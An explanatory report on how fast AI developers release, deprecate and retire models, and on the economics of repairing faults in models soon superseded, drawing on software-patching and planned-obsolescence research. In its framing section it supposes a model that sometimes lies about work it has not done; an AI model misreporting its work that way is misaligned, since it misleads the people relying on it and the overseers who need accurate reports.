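# How short product lifecycles and model retirement affect investment in AI safety

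## How AI models are released, replaced and retired

The product lifecycle of AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begins when a developer releases a model and ends when it stops serving that model, usually after releasing a newer one. In 2026 the leading developers have released new top models every two or three months, sometimes faster, while many older models stay in service for a year or longer. This matters for AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, because developers and users discover many of a model's faults only after release. A developer that learns of a fault can repair the current model, leave the repair to the next model, or do nothing. The choice depends partly on how long the current model will stay in service and how soon the next one will be released.

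### What a developer can change after release

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. The developer sets the weights by training the model. A long initial run on text and other data gives it its general abilities. Shorter rounds on example conversations and graded answers then teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and generally behave as the developer wants. To fix unwanted behavior in the model itself, the developer has to train it further, because there is no line of code behind the behavior that a programmer could correct. The result is technically a different model, which may also differ in ways nobody intended.

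Customers who build products on a model dislike unexpected changes, so developers let them request a snapshot, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name. The launch version of GPT-5, for example, is "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An alias is a name that the developer can point at different snapshots over time. Google pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that used the alias switched to the new model each time without any change to its code.

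Google could do this because the weights never left its computers. Customers use most leading models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Whoever runs the model can replace the weights behind its name, add a filter or switch it off for every customer at once.

Some developers publish their models' weights as files that anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot change or recall the copies people already have. Google Cloud scheduled its hosted versions of two such models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to end on 21 October 2026, but people who have the files can keep running them for as long as they like.

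### Lifecycle stages and notice

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four stages in a model's lifecycle. Anthropic fully supports an *active* model and recommends using it. A *legacy* model will receive no more updates. A *deprecated* model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and named a replacement. Once a model is *retired*, requests to it fail.

OpenAI has three stages: active, deprecated and shutdown. In August 2026 its *Deprecations* page also defined "legacy", much as Anthropic does, as a label for models that no longer receive updates, but by mid-November OpenAI had dropped the term. Anthropic still uses it but currently lists no model under it. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026 and has been followed by four newer Opus models, is still listed as active. So customers cannot find out from either company's page when the developer stopped working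 on a given model.

Microsoft resells models from OpenAI and others through its cloud platform, Foundry, and divides their lifecycle into five stages. During *preview*, the weights may still change. At *general availability* they are final, and Microsoft promises that later security patches to the surrounding software won't change the model's outputs. An optional *legacy* stage means only that better models exist. *Deprecated* models are closed to new customers, and *retired* ones return an error. Under these terms, a safety fix that changes how a generally available model behaves has to be released as a new version, which customers must then move to.

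Google sells its models through two channels with separate rules. In its developer API, Google labels models as stable, preview or experimental, and says the stable ones "usually don't change". Google Cloud, the channel for larger businesses, announces a stable model's retirement date only after the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the model one month before retirement.

Minimum notice varies a good deal:

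| Company | Minimum notice before a model stops working |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models, 30 days for previews |
| Google (developer API) | 2 weeks for previews, none stated for stable models |

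Microsoft's customers get more warning than its figure suggests, because the company sets a model's retirement date on the day the model becomes generally available, by default 18 months ahead. OpenAI's figure may overstate the warning it gives. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That was three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises in its policy. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say that either applied.

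Google, which states no minimum notice period for stable models, has given even less notice. In the spring of 2026 it gave users of Gemini 2.0 Flash 103 days. On 8 October it announced that it was deprecating Gemini 3.7 Flash and that requests for the model were already going to its replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Longer notice has safety benefits as well as a drawback, which is that the old model keeps running in the meantime.

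### Time in service and time as the newest model

The table gives two measures of a model's life, based mostly on dates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Service life is the time from a model's release until requests to it stop working. Time as newest model is the time from its release until the developer releases a successor in the same line. For GPT-4o, the successor is the next snapshot, from November 2024.

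| Model | Released | Requests stop | Service life | Time as newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 106 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 98 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 141 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | under 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | not before 9 Jun 2027 | at least 12 months | 84 days |
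| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | not before 1 Sep 2027 | at least 12 months | 69 days |

Anthropic usually sets a model's earliest retirement date exactly one year after its release, so the release dates given here for the Fable models are inferred from their earliest retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* confirm the one-year gap for Claude Fable 5.2, which became available on Google's platform on 9 November 2026 and which Anthropic will not retire before 9 November 2027.

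A model stops being the newest in its line much sooner than it is retired. This pattern is recent in Anthropic's Opus line. Claude Opus 3 was in service for 22 months and was the newest Opus for about two thirds of that time, counting from the dates in the snapshots' names, which can be some days or weeks before the actual release. From February to September 2026, the gaps between Opus releases were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Fable 5 was the newest Fable for less than a quarter of its guaranteed minimum of one year in service.

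OpenAI's recommended replacements for retiring models also change quickly. Two months into GPT-5's six-month notice period, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft doesn't name a replacement until 90 to 120 days before a retirement, reasoning that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one when customers need it.

A model can have several retirement dates, because each company that sells access to it sets its own. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Claude Opus 4.7 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 2 October 2026, while Anthropic will serve that model until at least April 2027. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, but Microsoft planned to keep it until February 2027, according to the June 2026 version of its schedule. Under Microsoft's schedule, customers who have trained their own variants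 of the August 2024 GPT-4o can also keep using them until October 2027, more than three years after the original came out.

### Whether service lives are shrinking

OpenAI has broadly been withdrawing models sooner after release. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted 40 months, the first GPT-4o 29, o1 22, GPT-4.1 21 and GPT-5 16. The trend does not hold for all earlier models, since a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot also from June 2023 lasted only 15 months. Recent models can also make the trend look stronger than it is. GPT-5.4 nano, released in March 2026, will last little more than a year, but any 2026 model that already has a shutdown date is bound to be among the shorter-lived ones. GPT-5.4 itself had no shutdown date in mid-November.

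Retirement dates that a company sets in advance for every model are better evidence, and Microsoft's dates support the claim that lifecycles are getting shorter. Microsoft gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 eighteen months each, but gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 twelve months each. As a result, GPT-5.2 is due to leave Microsoft's platform two months before the older GPT-5.

At Anthropic, model lifetimes shortened at first but then stopped shrinking. Again counting from the dates in the models' names, Sonnet 3 lasted 17 months, the two versions of Sonnet 3.5 lasted 16 and 12, Sonnet 3.7 lasted 12, Sonnet 4 lasted 13 and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. The one-year minimum seems to keep lifetimes from falling further, and recent models have lasted slightly longer than it requires.

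Google, by contrast, kept its models in service for increasingly long periods until the autumn of 2026. Google Cloud served each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for exactly a year and scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash for almost sixteen months. Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted over seventeen months on the developer API. Gemini 3.5 Flash then lasted only 142 days on that API, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 56. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model and is due to retire it after 63 days. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, says requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. In these cases, requests under the old name still work but go to a different model, so the old model's service life is over. These retirements apply only to the developer API. On 16 November, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash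 among the models its business customers could use.

The claim is true of OpenAI and Microsoft but out of date for Anthropic. It very recently became true of Google's developer API, where it applies especially strongly. Google's example also shows that a developer can almost eliminate the gap between releasing a new model and retiring the old one if it is willing to move customers without asking them.

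### Why developers retire models at all

Keeping an old model available costs money even when few people use it. Its weights have to stay in the memory of expensive chips, ready for the next request, and engineers have to keep it working as the systems around it change. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of serving models publicly grow roughly in line with the number of models.

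If service life stays the same, more frequent releases raise the cost of keeping models in service. If a developer releases a model in some line every *T* days and serves each one for *L* days, about *L*/*T* models from that line are in service at any time. With a service life of one year, a release every six months means two models in service, and a release every two months means six. If the cost per model stays constant, the total cost triples. The developer can pay the higher cost, release less often, or shorten the service life.

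Anthropic published no figures, and a company that wants to retire models has reason to stress the cost of keeping them. But Google has acted as though it faces the same constraint. On 18 September 2026, it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users to save capacity, adding that the models were not deprecated. Six weeks later, it deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. OpenAI gave less pressing reasons for a large batch of retirements it announced in April 2026, citing reliability and making it easier for developers to pick the right model.

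Anthropic and OpenAI both list their model retirements, and neither company attributes any of them to a safety defect. Both introduce their lists by noting that newer models are safer and more capable. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to withdraw a model early over safety or security. Ordinary retirement dates, however, depend on cost and capacity, so a known fault does not normally change when a model is retired.

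Developers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back.

### The questions that follow

Suppose that in the last week of August 2026 Anthropic had found that Claude Fable 5 sometimes lied about work it had not done. This would be known misbehavior, meaning harmful or unwanted conduct that the developer has observed or heard about. Fable 5.1 was days from release, but Fable 5 would remain in service for at least nine more months.

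Anthropic may not have had enough reason to retrain Fable 5, given how soon most of the attention and many of the customers would move on. If short product lives weaken that incentive, developers may leave known faults unrepaired when they would have fixed them in a longer-lived product. Perhaps the repair would simply have gone into Fable 5.1 or 5.2. The outcome would then depend on whether the work was done there and whether the new model inherited the fault anyway. Either way, some customers would have kept sending requests to Fable 5 into the summer of 2027. How much harm the old version still did would depend on how many customers stayed, what they used it for, and whether anything short of retraining could protect them.

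## When it pays to fix a product that will soon be replaced

Anthropic's reasons for repairing Claude Fable 5 in that last week of August would have depended on what the repair cost and how much more people would use the model. A repair helps only people who use the model after the repair is ready. Economists have studied similar choices in software and in durable goods such as cars and copiers, but their results only partly apply to AI models, mainly because developers rent out most leading models instead of selling them.

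### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about its own profit gains from a fix when

*s* × *h* × *U* + *V* > *C*

The fix prevents an average of *h* dollars of harm per use, and *U* is the number of uses left once the fix is ready. The developer bears a share *s* of that harm. *V* is the fix's value to the developer in later models, and *C* is its cost.

The share *s* is usually well below 1 because other people bear much of the harm. If a model gives a bookkeeper a false figure, the bookkeeper and the client may lose money, while the developer may lose only some goodwill. In worse cases, the developer loses customers or has to defend a lawsuit. Laws that make developers pay for more of the harm raise *s*, but *s* falls for the very largest harms because a company can't lose more than it owns.

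The cost *C* includes the chips needed for retraining, tests of the changed model, and the trouble customers have when its behavior shifts. An AI developer can sometimes spend less by filtering requests instead, though a filter may avert less harm than retraining would. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) found a similar practice in cloud services, where engineers under time pressure resolved 56% of the incidents caused by software bugs without patching the faulty code.

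The model's lifecycle determines *U*. Suppose people use a model *a* times a day while it is the newest and *b* times a day afterwards. Its successor comes out on day *T*, and service ends on day *L*. If the developer discovers the fault on day *D* and needs *W* days to repair it, the remaining uses are

*U* = *a* × (*T* − *D* − *W*) + *b* × (*L* − *T*)

as long as the fix is ready before the successor comes out. After that, there are only *b* uses a day left to protect.

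### An invented example

The figures in this example are imaginary. A model is the newest for 75 days and stays in service for 420. People use it 10 million times a day while it is the newest and 2 million times a day after that. In one use in 100,000, a fault costs somebody $100, so the average harm per use is a tenth of a cent. The developer bears 20% of that harm. The developer discovers the fault on day 40 and can have a fix ready on day 60 for $300,000.

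The fix would protect 150 million uses in the fifteen days before the successor comes out and 690 million afterwards. It would avert $840,000 of harm, nearly three times its cost. But the developer's share of that is $168,000, less than the fix costs, so the developer doesn't fix the fault. The table compares this case with one where the model has a longer life and one where the fix also protects one successor.

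| | Short life | Long life | Short life, fix also protects one successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time as newest model | 75 days | 400 days | 75 days each |
| Service life | 420 days | 1,200 days | 420 days each |
| Uses the fix protects | 840 million | 5 billion | 2.28 billion |
| Harm averted | $840,000 | $5 million | $2.28 million |
| Developer's share | $168,000 | $1 million | $456,000 |
| Cost of the fix | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
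| Does the developer fix it? | No | Yes | Yes |

In the short case, slow engineering is a minor part of the problem. At 10 million uses a day for all 420 days, the model would have been used 4.2 billion times. The fix misses 400 million of those uses because the fault isn't discovered until day 40, and another 200 million during the twenty days of repair work. The drop in use after day 75 removes 2.76 billion more. Even a fix ready on the day of release would be worth only $288,000 to the developer, less than it costs.

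The fix breaks even if the model has 1.5 billion uses left. It would have that many if it were the newest model for 158 days instead of 75, or if it stayed in service for 750 days instead of 420. So a developer can restore the incentive to fix faults by releasing models less often or retiring them later, although retiring them later also exposes more people to any fault the developer doesn't fix. The developer would also fix the short-lived model if it bore 36% of the harm instead of 20%.

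In the short case, 82% of the avertable harm occurs after the model has stopped being the newest, compared with 32% in the long case. This difference matters because the developer's share of the harm may fall below 20% once a newer model is out. Journalists and prospective customers mostly look at the newest model, so a failure in an older one probably does less damage to the developer's reputation. If the share dropped to 5% on day 75, the fix would be worth $64,500 to the developer, about a fifth of what it costs.

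The long case assumes that people keep using the model at the full rate for 400 days. They probably wouldn't in a market where rivals release better models every few months, so a developer that slowed its own releases might get less extra use out of each model than the table shows.

### Repairing now or in the successor

The last column of the table depends on carry-over, the share of a fix's value that comes from later models. Here that share is $288,000 out of $456,000, or 63%. A 46% chance that the fix fully protects the successor is enough to cover the cost. By this measure, reusable training examples are worth more than an adjustment that works for only one set of weights.

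But even a fix worth making may not reach the model in which the fault was found. Suppose the developer could build the same repair into the successor for $100,000, because it is training that model anyway. If it waited, it would gain $288,000 and spend $100,000, for a net gain of $188,000. If it repaired the current model now and carried the fix over, it would gain $456,000 and spend $300,000, for a net gain of only $156,000, so it waits.

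More generally, when the developer can repair the successor either way, it will repair the current model only if the extra cost of doing so is below its share of the harm still to come from that model. In the example, the extra cost is $200,000 and the share is $168,000, so the developer leaves the current model unrepaired and $840,000 of avoidable harm occurs. Carry-over doesn't affect this comparison, because the successor gets the repair in both cases. It gives the developer a reason to make the repair in some model, and a short life is a reason to make it in the next one.

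### Selling first and fixing later

A software company pays once to write a patch and can then distribute it for almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that recalls a car has to pay for every vehicle it repairs. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) analyzes how this difference affects when companies release products. Because the cost of a patch is fixed, patching pays better when more people use the software, so the company has an incentive to release early with more bugs and fix them later, when its market is larger. Compared with a monopolist that makes physical goods at similar cost, a software monopolist releases a buggier product and then invests more in fixing it.

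Less intuitively, Arora and colleagues find that the software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. An early, buggy release is therefore not a failure in itself, since customers get to use the product sooner. In a 2003 version of the paper, they added a competitor to the model. There, the company whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and made up for it with more patching.

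All this depends on the company still having a reason to patch later. In the invented example, the market for the faulty model shrinks by 80% on day 75, when in the theory it should be growing. The company has as much incentive as before to release early, but little incentive left to patch that model. The larger market is for the successor, so any fixing the company does later will be done there.

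AI developers also differ from traditional software companies in running the product themselves. Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, compared vendors that run their software as an online service with vendors whose customers install it on their own machines. They found that the online vendor's best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. The online vendor also makes more profit.

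This is consistent with the formula above, in which a larger *s* always makes a fix more attractive, because the formula takes the release date and the fault as given. In Choudhary and Zhang's model, the vendor chooses when to release as well as how much to fix. Patching a smaller proportion of defects can also mean making more repairs. A vendor that releases a product with 100 defects and patches 80% of them makes 80 repairs and leaves 20 defects, while one that releases a product with 150 defects and patches 70% makes 105 repairs and leaves 45. So the fact that developers run their own models, and suffer some of the consequences when these fail, is weak grounds for expecting fewer faults.

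*Patching the Cloud* finds that the online vendor may leave *fewer* defects in place than would be socially efficient, even though it leaves more than the traditional vendor does. Together with the result on release dates, this is a good reason not to treat every unfixed bug as a market failure, because some bugs cost more to fix than the fix is worth.

How far that reassurance extends to AI safety depends on who is harmed. Customers who suffer from a bug can pay less for the product or stop using it, which reduces the vendor's revenue. Someone defrauded with a model's help was never a customer and can't put that pressure on the developer. The larger the share of harm that falls on such people, the less a vendor's choices indicate what is good for everyone. Both papers are also theoretical, and both concern the release and repair of a single product with no successor due within weeks.

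### Planned obsolescence

When products have short lives, people often suspect that companies want them to become useless so that customers have to buy again. Economists call this planned obsolescence. *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (Bulow, 1986) starts from the simple objection that rational customers pay less for a product that won't last, so the company would seem to gain nothing by making it worse.

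The answer builds on an idea from *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972). A monopolist that sells a long-lasting machine at a high price is tempted to cut the price once the keenest buyers have one, so that it can sell to everyone else. The cut lowers the value of the machines already sold, but their owners bear that loss. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay the high price. Coase argued that in the extreme case the monopolist could never charge more than the cost of making one more machine. *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* (Waldman, 2004) explains that leasing avoids the problem because a company that leases its machines still owns them all, so it would bear the loss itself and has no reason to cause it.

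Bulow showed that a monopolist that has to sell its machines rather than rent them out can protect itself by making machines that wear out, because fewer old machines then remain to hold down the later price. In one of his numerical examples, machines cost $20 each to build in the first period and $10 in the second, and making the first-period machines last adds nothing to their cost. A company that rents out its machines builds 45, makes all of them last, and earns $4,050. A company that has to sell builds 40, lets half of them wear out after the first period, then builds another 35, and earns $3,725. Customers do somewhat better when the company sells, but the company loses more than they gain.

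New products can have the same effect as worn-out ones. Waldman (1996), in *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision*, showed that a monopolist that sells its output has an incentive to fund research that makes its earlier products less valuable, even though this ultimately lowers its own profit. This seems much closer to the AI industry, where a better model can make the last one look dated within weeks. But this result also depends on the company selling its output instead of renting it.

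Most customers of leading AI models own nothing that a new release could devalue in this way. They pay by the request or by subscription, so when an old model loses its appeal, the developer loses the income. Nobody can resell access to an old model, whereas Bulow assumes that owners can sell their used machines at the market price. An old model competes with a new one only if the developer keeps offering it. Models also don't wear out. And the leading developers have rivals, which in Bulow's analysis gives each of them a reason to make its products last longer, because machines that stay in use can discourage competitors from producing more.

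Under the classic theory, then, a developer that rents out its models has no reason to shorten their lives on purpose. One partial exception comes from the work customers do when they write instructions for a particular model and test their products with it. Customers own that work, and some of it loses its value when the developer retires the model, much as Coase's machines do. Bulow thought that planned obsolescence might be mainly about how often a company introduces new products and how well these work with older ones.

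Rivalry between companies that rent gives a better explanation of the short intervals. Fishman and Rob (1997), in *Product Durability and Innovations*, studied two companies that can each release an improved product by paying a fixed cost *F*. The longer they wait after the last release, the bigger the improvement, *g*(*t*). When the companies rent out their products, a new one appears after the interval *t* at which

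*g*(*t*) = *r* × *F*

where *r* is the interest rate. That is the earliest moment at which the extra rent covers the interest on the cost of development. If the leading company waited any longer it would make a profit, and its rival would get in first to take that profit. The race goes on until the whole gain from new products has gone into developing them, and the intervals are shorter than would be best for society.

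Selling slows the race to release new products, because customers who own a version that still works will pay only for what the new one adds until the next arrives. Market structure also matters. In earlier work by the same two economists, a monopolist that rents its products releases new ones at the right pace.

Fishman and Rob assume that products are rented, keep improving and have no second-hand market, which fits AI models fairly well. They also assume that all customers are alike and that everyone drops the old version as soon as a new one appears. This leaves out the people who stay on old models, who suffer most of the avertable harm in the short-lived example. Their analysis also doesn't include product faults that could be fixed. It supports the narrower claim that competition can make *T* shorter than customers would want, which by the formula above makes a fix less valuable to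 the developer.

### How fast a model has to earn back its cost

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gives some evidence of how strong this competition is. It covers the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, from its release in August 2025 to that of GPT-5.2 in December, a little longer than the 98 days before GPT-5.1 came out. It estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that period and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to answer requests. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining gross profit of roughly $2 billion.

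In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. At half a billion dollars of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to earn that back. GPT-5's service life is 16 months, but people were not going to keep using it at the launch rate for that long. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. On Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page, which ranks models by overall capability, GPT-5 was first of 136 at its release and later 71st of 242.

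These numbers are rough. OpenAI doesn't publish earnings for each model, so the revenue figure covers everything it sold in those months, including older models. Which research to count toward GPT-5 is a judgment call, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that some of it probably informed later models too, which is the same kind of carry-over that a safety fix has.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a model can pay for itself even while its developer loses money. In his simplified example, described in Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company is already spending far more on the next one. The estimate for GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI was not in that position in late 2025. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the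 company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion, up from $4.7 billion the quarter before. Operating profit is normally what remains after research spending, so sales in that quarter would have covered work on future models as well, which is more than Amodei's argument requires. A developer that soon replaces its models can evidently still make a profit, at least while revenue grows this fast.

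A developer with only a few months to earn back billions can still have reason to fix its current model. The $5 billion was already spent, so it should have had no effect on whether OpenAI repaired GPT-5. Time pressure affects the decision through *C*, because the engineers and chips that would repair the current model could be working on the next one.

Delaying the next model can easily be the largest cost. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's gross profit at about $16 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, which is another invented figure, each day of delay caused by repair work would cost OpenAI $1.6 million, more than five times the price of the entire fix in the example. A separate team with its own chips would avoid much of the delay, but a developer has to decide to pay for one before it knows what faults will turn up.

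### Why short lives may do little damage

Short product lives make fixes less profitable, but they also limit how long a fault can do harm. In the example, if nobody repairs the fault, the short-lived model causes $1.44 million of harm over its service life and the long-lived model causes $5.6 million. If the developer has the fix in place on day 60, the long-lived model causes $600,000. So the long life is better only if the developer makes the repair. If developers seldom repair models after release, customers are safer with short-lived models, provided the fault doesn't return in the successor. If it does return, each new model adds another $1.44 million of harm.

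Most of the remaining damage comes from people who keep using the old model after its successor is released. If the developer moved everyone to a repaired successor on day 75, as Google did when it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, waiting for the successor would leave $150,000 of preventable harm instead of $840,000. Fast releases would then deliver fixes quickly. They are more worrying when a model is soon superseded but stays in service long afterwards, as is mostly the case for Anthropic and OpenAI customers.

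Some economists go further and argue that short product lives can be beneficial. *Planned Obsolescence as an Engine of Technological Progress* (Fishman, Gandal and Shy, 1993) showed that competitive markets can produce goods that last too long. Customers who own something durable have less reason to buy an improved version, so companies have less reason to develop one. Products that deteriorate quickly may then be necessary for progress, and customers may prefer them. For AI safety, the strength of this argument depends on how much safer each new model is than the last. If the improvement is real, slowing releases to make repairs more profitable could leave people worse off.

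The other main defense is that developers want to keep their customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the prospect of repeat purchases keeps a company honest without help from the courts only if the price is far enough above cost that a company caught cheating would lose more in future profits than it gained. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, similarly concluded that when buyers can't see quality in advance, good products have to sell at a premium. Otherwise a company would do better to lower the quality quietly and collect the profits until buyers noticed.

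On this view the life of a single model hardly matters, because the company stands to lose its profit on all the models it will ever offer. OpenAI's gross profit in late 2025 was roughly $6 billion a year, which is 20,000 times the $300,000 cost of the fix. If ignoring the fault drove away customers who brought in one twenty-thousandth of that profit for a year, OpenAI would lose as much as the fix cost. In the formula, lost customers are part of *s*, so a developer with a valuable reputation could have an *s* far above 20%, or even above 1.

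There is some sign that customers punish disappointing models quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked three Opus models in a row and partly to a strong competing model from OpenAI. Seasonal effects may also have contributed. This is one commentator's reading, and the complaint was about how well the models worked in practice, so it doesn't show that customers would leave over a safety fault, which they might never notice.

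The reputation argument is weakest in assuming that customers notice faults in time. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputations work imperfectly because they reward quality only after a delay. If customers need four months to recognize a fault in a model that is the newest for two and a half, the developer is already selling another model by the time they recognize it. The fault still affects the developer's reputation if customers blame the developer and not just the old model. Rasmusen, in a paper on selling different products under one brand, finds that a company can carry a reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Successive versions of Claude are more like a single product than like the separate goods in that analysis, so Anthropic's reputation probably carries over, though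 not necessarily in full.

Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, considered customers who can judge quality only imperfectly, even after using the product. Better companies still end up with more customers, because fewer of theirs leave dissatisfied and word gets around. But this depends on some customers becoming dissatisfied. In the example, the fault appears once in 100,000 uses. Someone who uses the model 1,000 times a month would see it about once in eight years, and would probably take it for bad luck. A business that sends a million requests a day would see it ten times a day and could complain with evidence. Reputation should therefore work best for faults that large customers can count, as long as these customers are willing to change provider. It works least well for rare harms to individuals and for harms to people who never used the model.

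## How software companies patch, and what faster releases changed

Customers can punish a company for a fault only if they know about it, and they often learn about software security faults from outsiders. Researchers and hobbyists look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use to break into a system), report them to the vendor, and later publish them. Public databases record the dates, so economists can measure how long vendors take to release a patch and what leads them to release it sooner.

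### Deadlines and rivals

Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately. Many finders also set a deadline, often 90 days away, for publishing the details whether or not a patch is ready. While the flaw is secret, the vendor loses little by delaying a patch, because few attackers know about the flaw and customers can't complain about it. Publication alerts both groups, which raises the harm per use, *h* in the earlier formula, and probably the vendor's share of that harm, *s*.

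Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor needs 120 days to write a patch at its normal pace, or 80 days if it spends an extra $200,000. Until the patch is ready, the flaw costs the vendor $1,000 a day while it is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public. With no disclosure deadline, the flaw stays secret and hurrying saves 40 days at $1,000, or $40,000, so the vendor doesn't hurry. If the flaw will be made public after 90 days, hurrying saves ten days at $1,000 and 30 days at $20,000, or $610,000, which is more than the $200,000 it costs.

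A disclosure deadline is good policy only if vendors respond to it. Users get their patch sooner if the vendor meets the deadline, and attackers learn nothing early, but a missed deadline gives attackers the details before users have any protection.

Software vendors seem to release patches sooner when flaws are disclosed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

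Products from different vendors often contain the same flawed code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, used this overlap to separate two pressures on vendors to patch quickly. The first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw, which exposes every other vendor whose product has it. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Customers can also compare similar products and punish slow vendors, which brought patches forward by 52 days on average. A vendor with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner, as one would expect if a patch costs the same however many people use it.

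Those numbers come from a workshop version. The published article, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), also found both effects. Evidence from web browsers is less favorable to competition. The working version of *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) used patches from 2007 to 2016 and found that vendors responded faster in more concentrated markets, though less so when one vendor was too dominant. Part of the difference may be that browsers are free, so a vendor that patches slowly doesn't lose a sale.

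### Firefox's switch to six-week releases

Until 2011, Mozilla released a major version of its Firefox browser every 12 to 18 months, with smaller updates to existing versions in between. It then began releasing a major version every six weeks, partly to keep up with Google's Chrome. Mozilla argued at the time that small, frequent releases also improve quality. Because the same organization kept developing the same browser, researchers could treat the switch as a natural experiment, an unplanned chance to compare the browser before and after a change.

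*Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) studied crash reports from 2010 and 2011 and the bugs linked to them. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) followed 72,114 finished bug fixes and improvements in versions 1.0 to 27. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) looked at security flaws, mainly in versions 5 to 20.

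| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a crash bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days | Khomh and colleagues |
| Share of those bugs fixed | at least half in almost every version | under half in every version | Khomh and colleagues |
| Median running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | Khomh and colleagues |
| Median wait between finishing a fix and releasing it | 54 days | 104 days | da Costa and colleagues |
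| Vulnerabilities disclosed per six weeks | 22 | 30 | Clark and colleagues |

The number of crash bugs users reported per day did not change significantly, but Mozilla fixed a smaller share of them. One of its engineers explained to Khomh and colleagues that under the old schedule easy and hard bugs all had a year or more, but "now the harder ones get pushed out to later releases". A second engineer thought that more people were testing early versions and that Mozilla was worse at sorting their reports. Reports before release did rise from an average of 2.6 a day to 10.7, although the medians were close, at 1.6 and 1.8.

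The drop from 16 days to 6 is weaker evidence of faster work than it looks. The median counts only bugs that were fixed, so postponing the hard ones lowers it even if nobody works faster. The versions released every six weeks were also the newest in the data, so their slowest fixes had had less time to be finished. Da Costa and colleagues, whose data run to 2014 and cover more than crashes, found medians of 9 days before the switch to faster releases and 6 days after, a difference they considered negligible.

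The earlier crashes are also hard to attribute to the faster release schedule. One of the engineers pointed out that Mozilla had made several large technical changes around the release of Firefox 4, just before the switch.

Developers spent more of their effort on fixing bugs after the switch. In the median version, bug fixes made up 88% of code changes, up from 76% before. Developers postponed the difficult bugs, but they did not neglect repairs in favor of new features.

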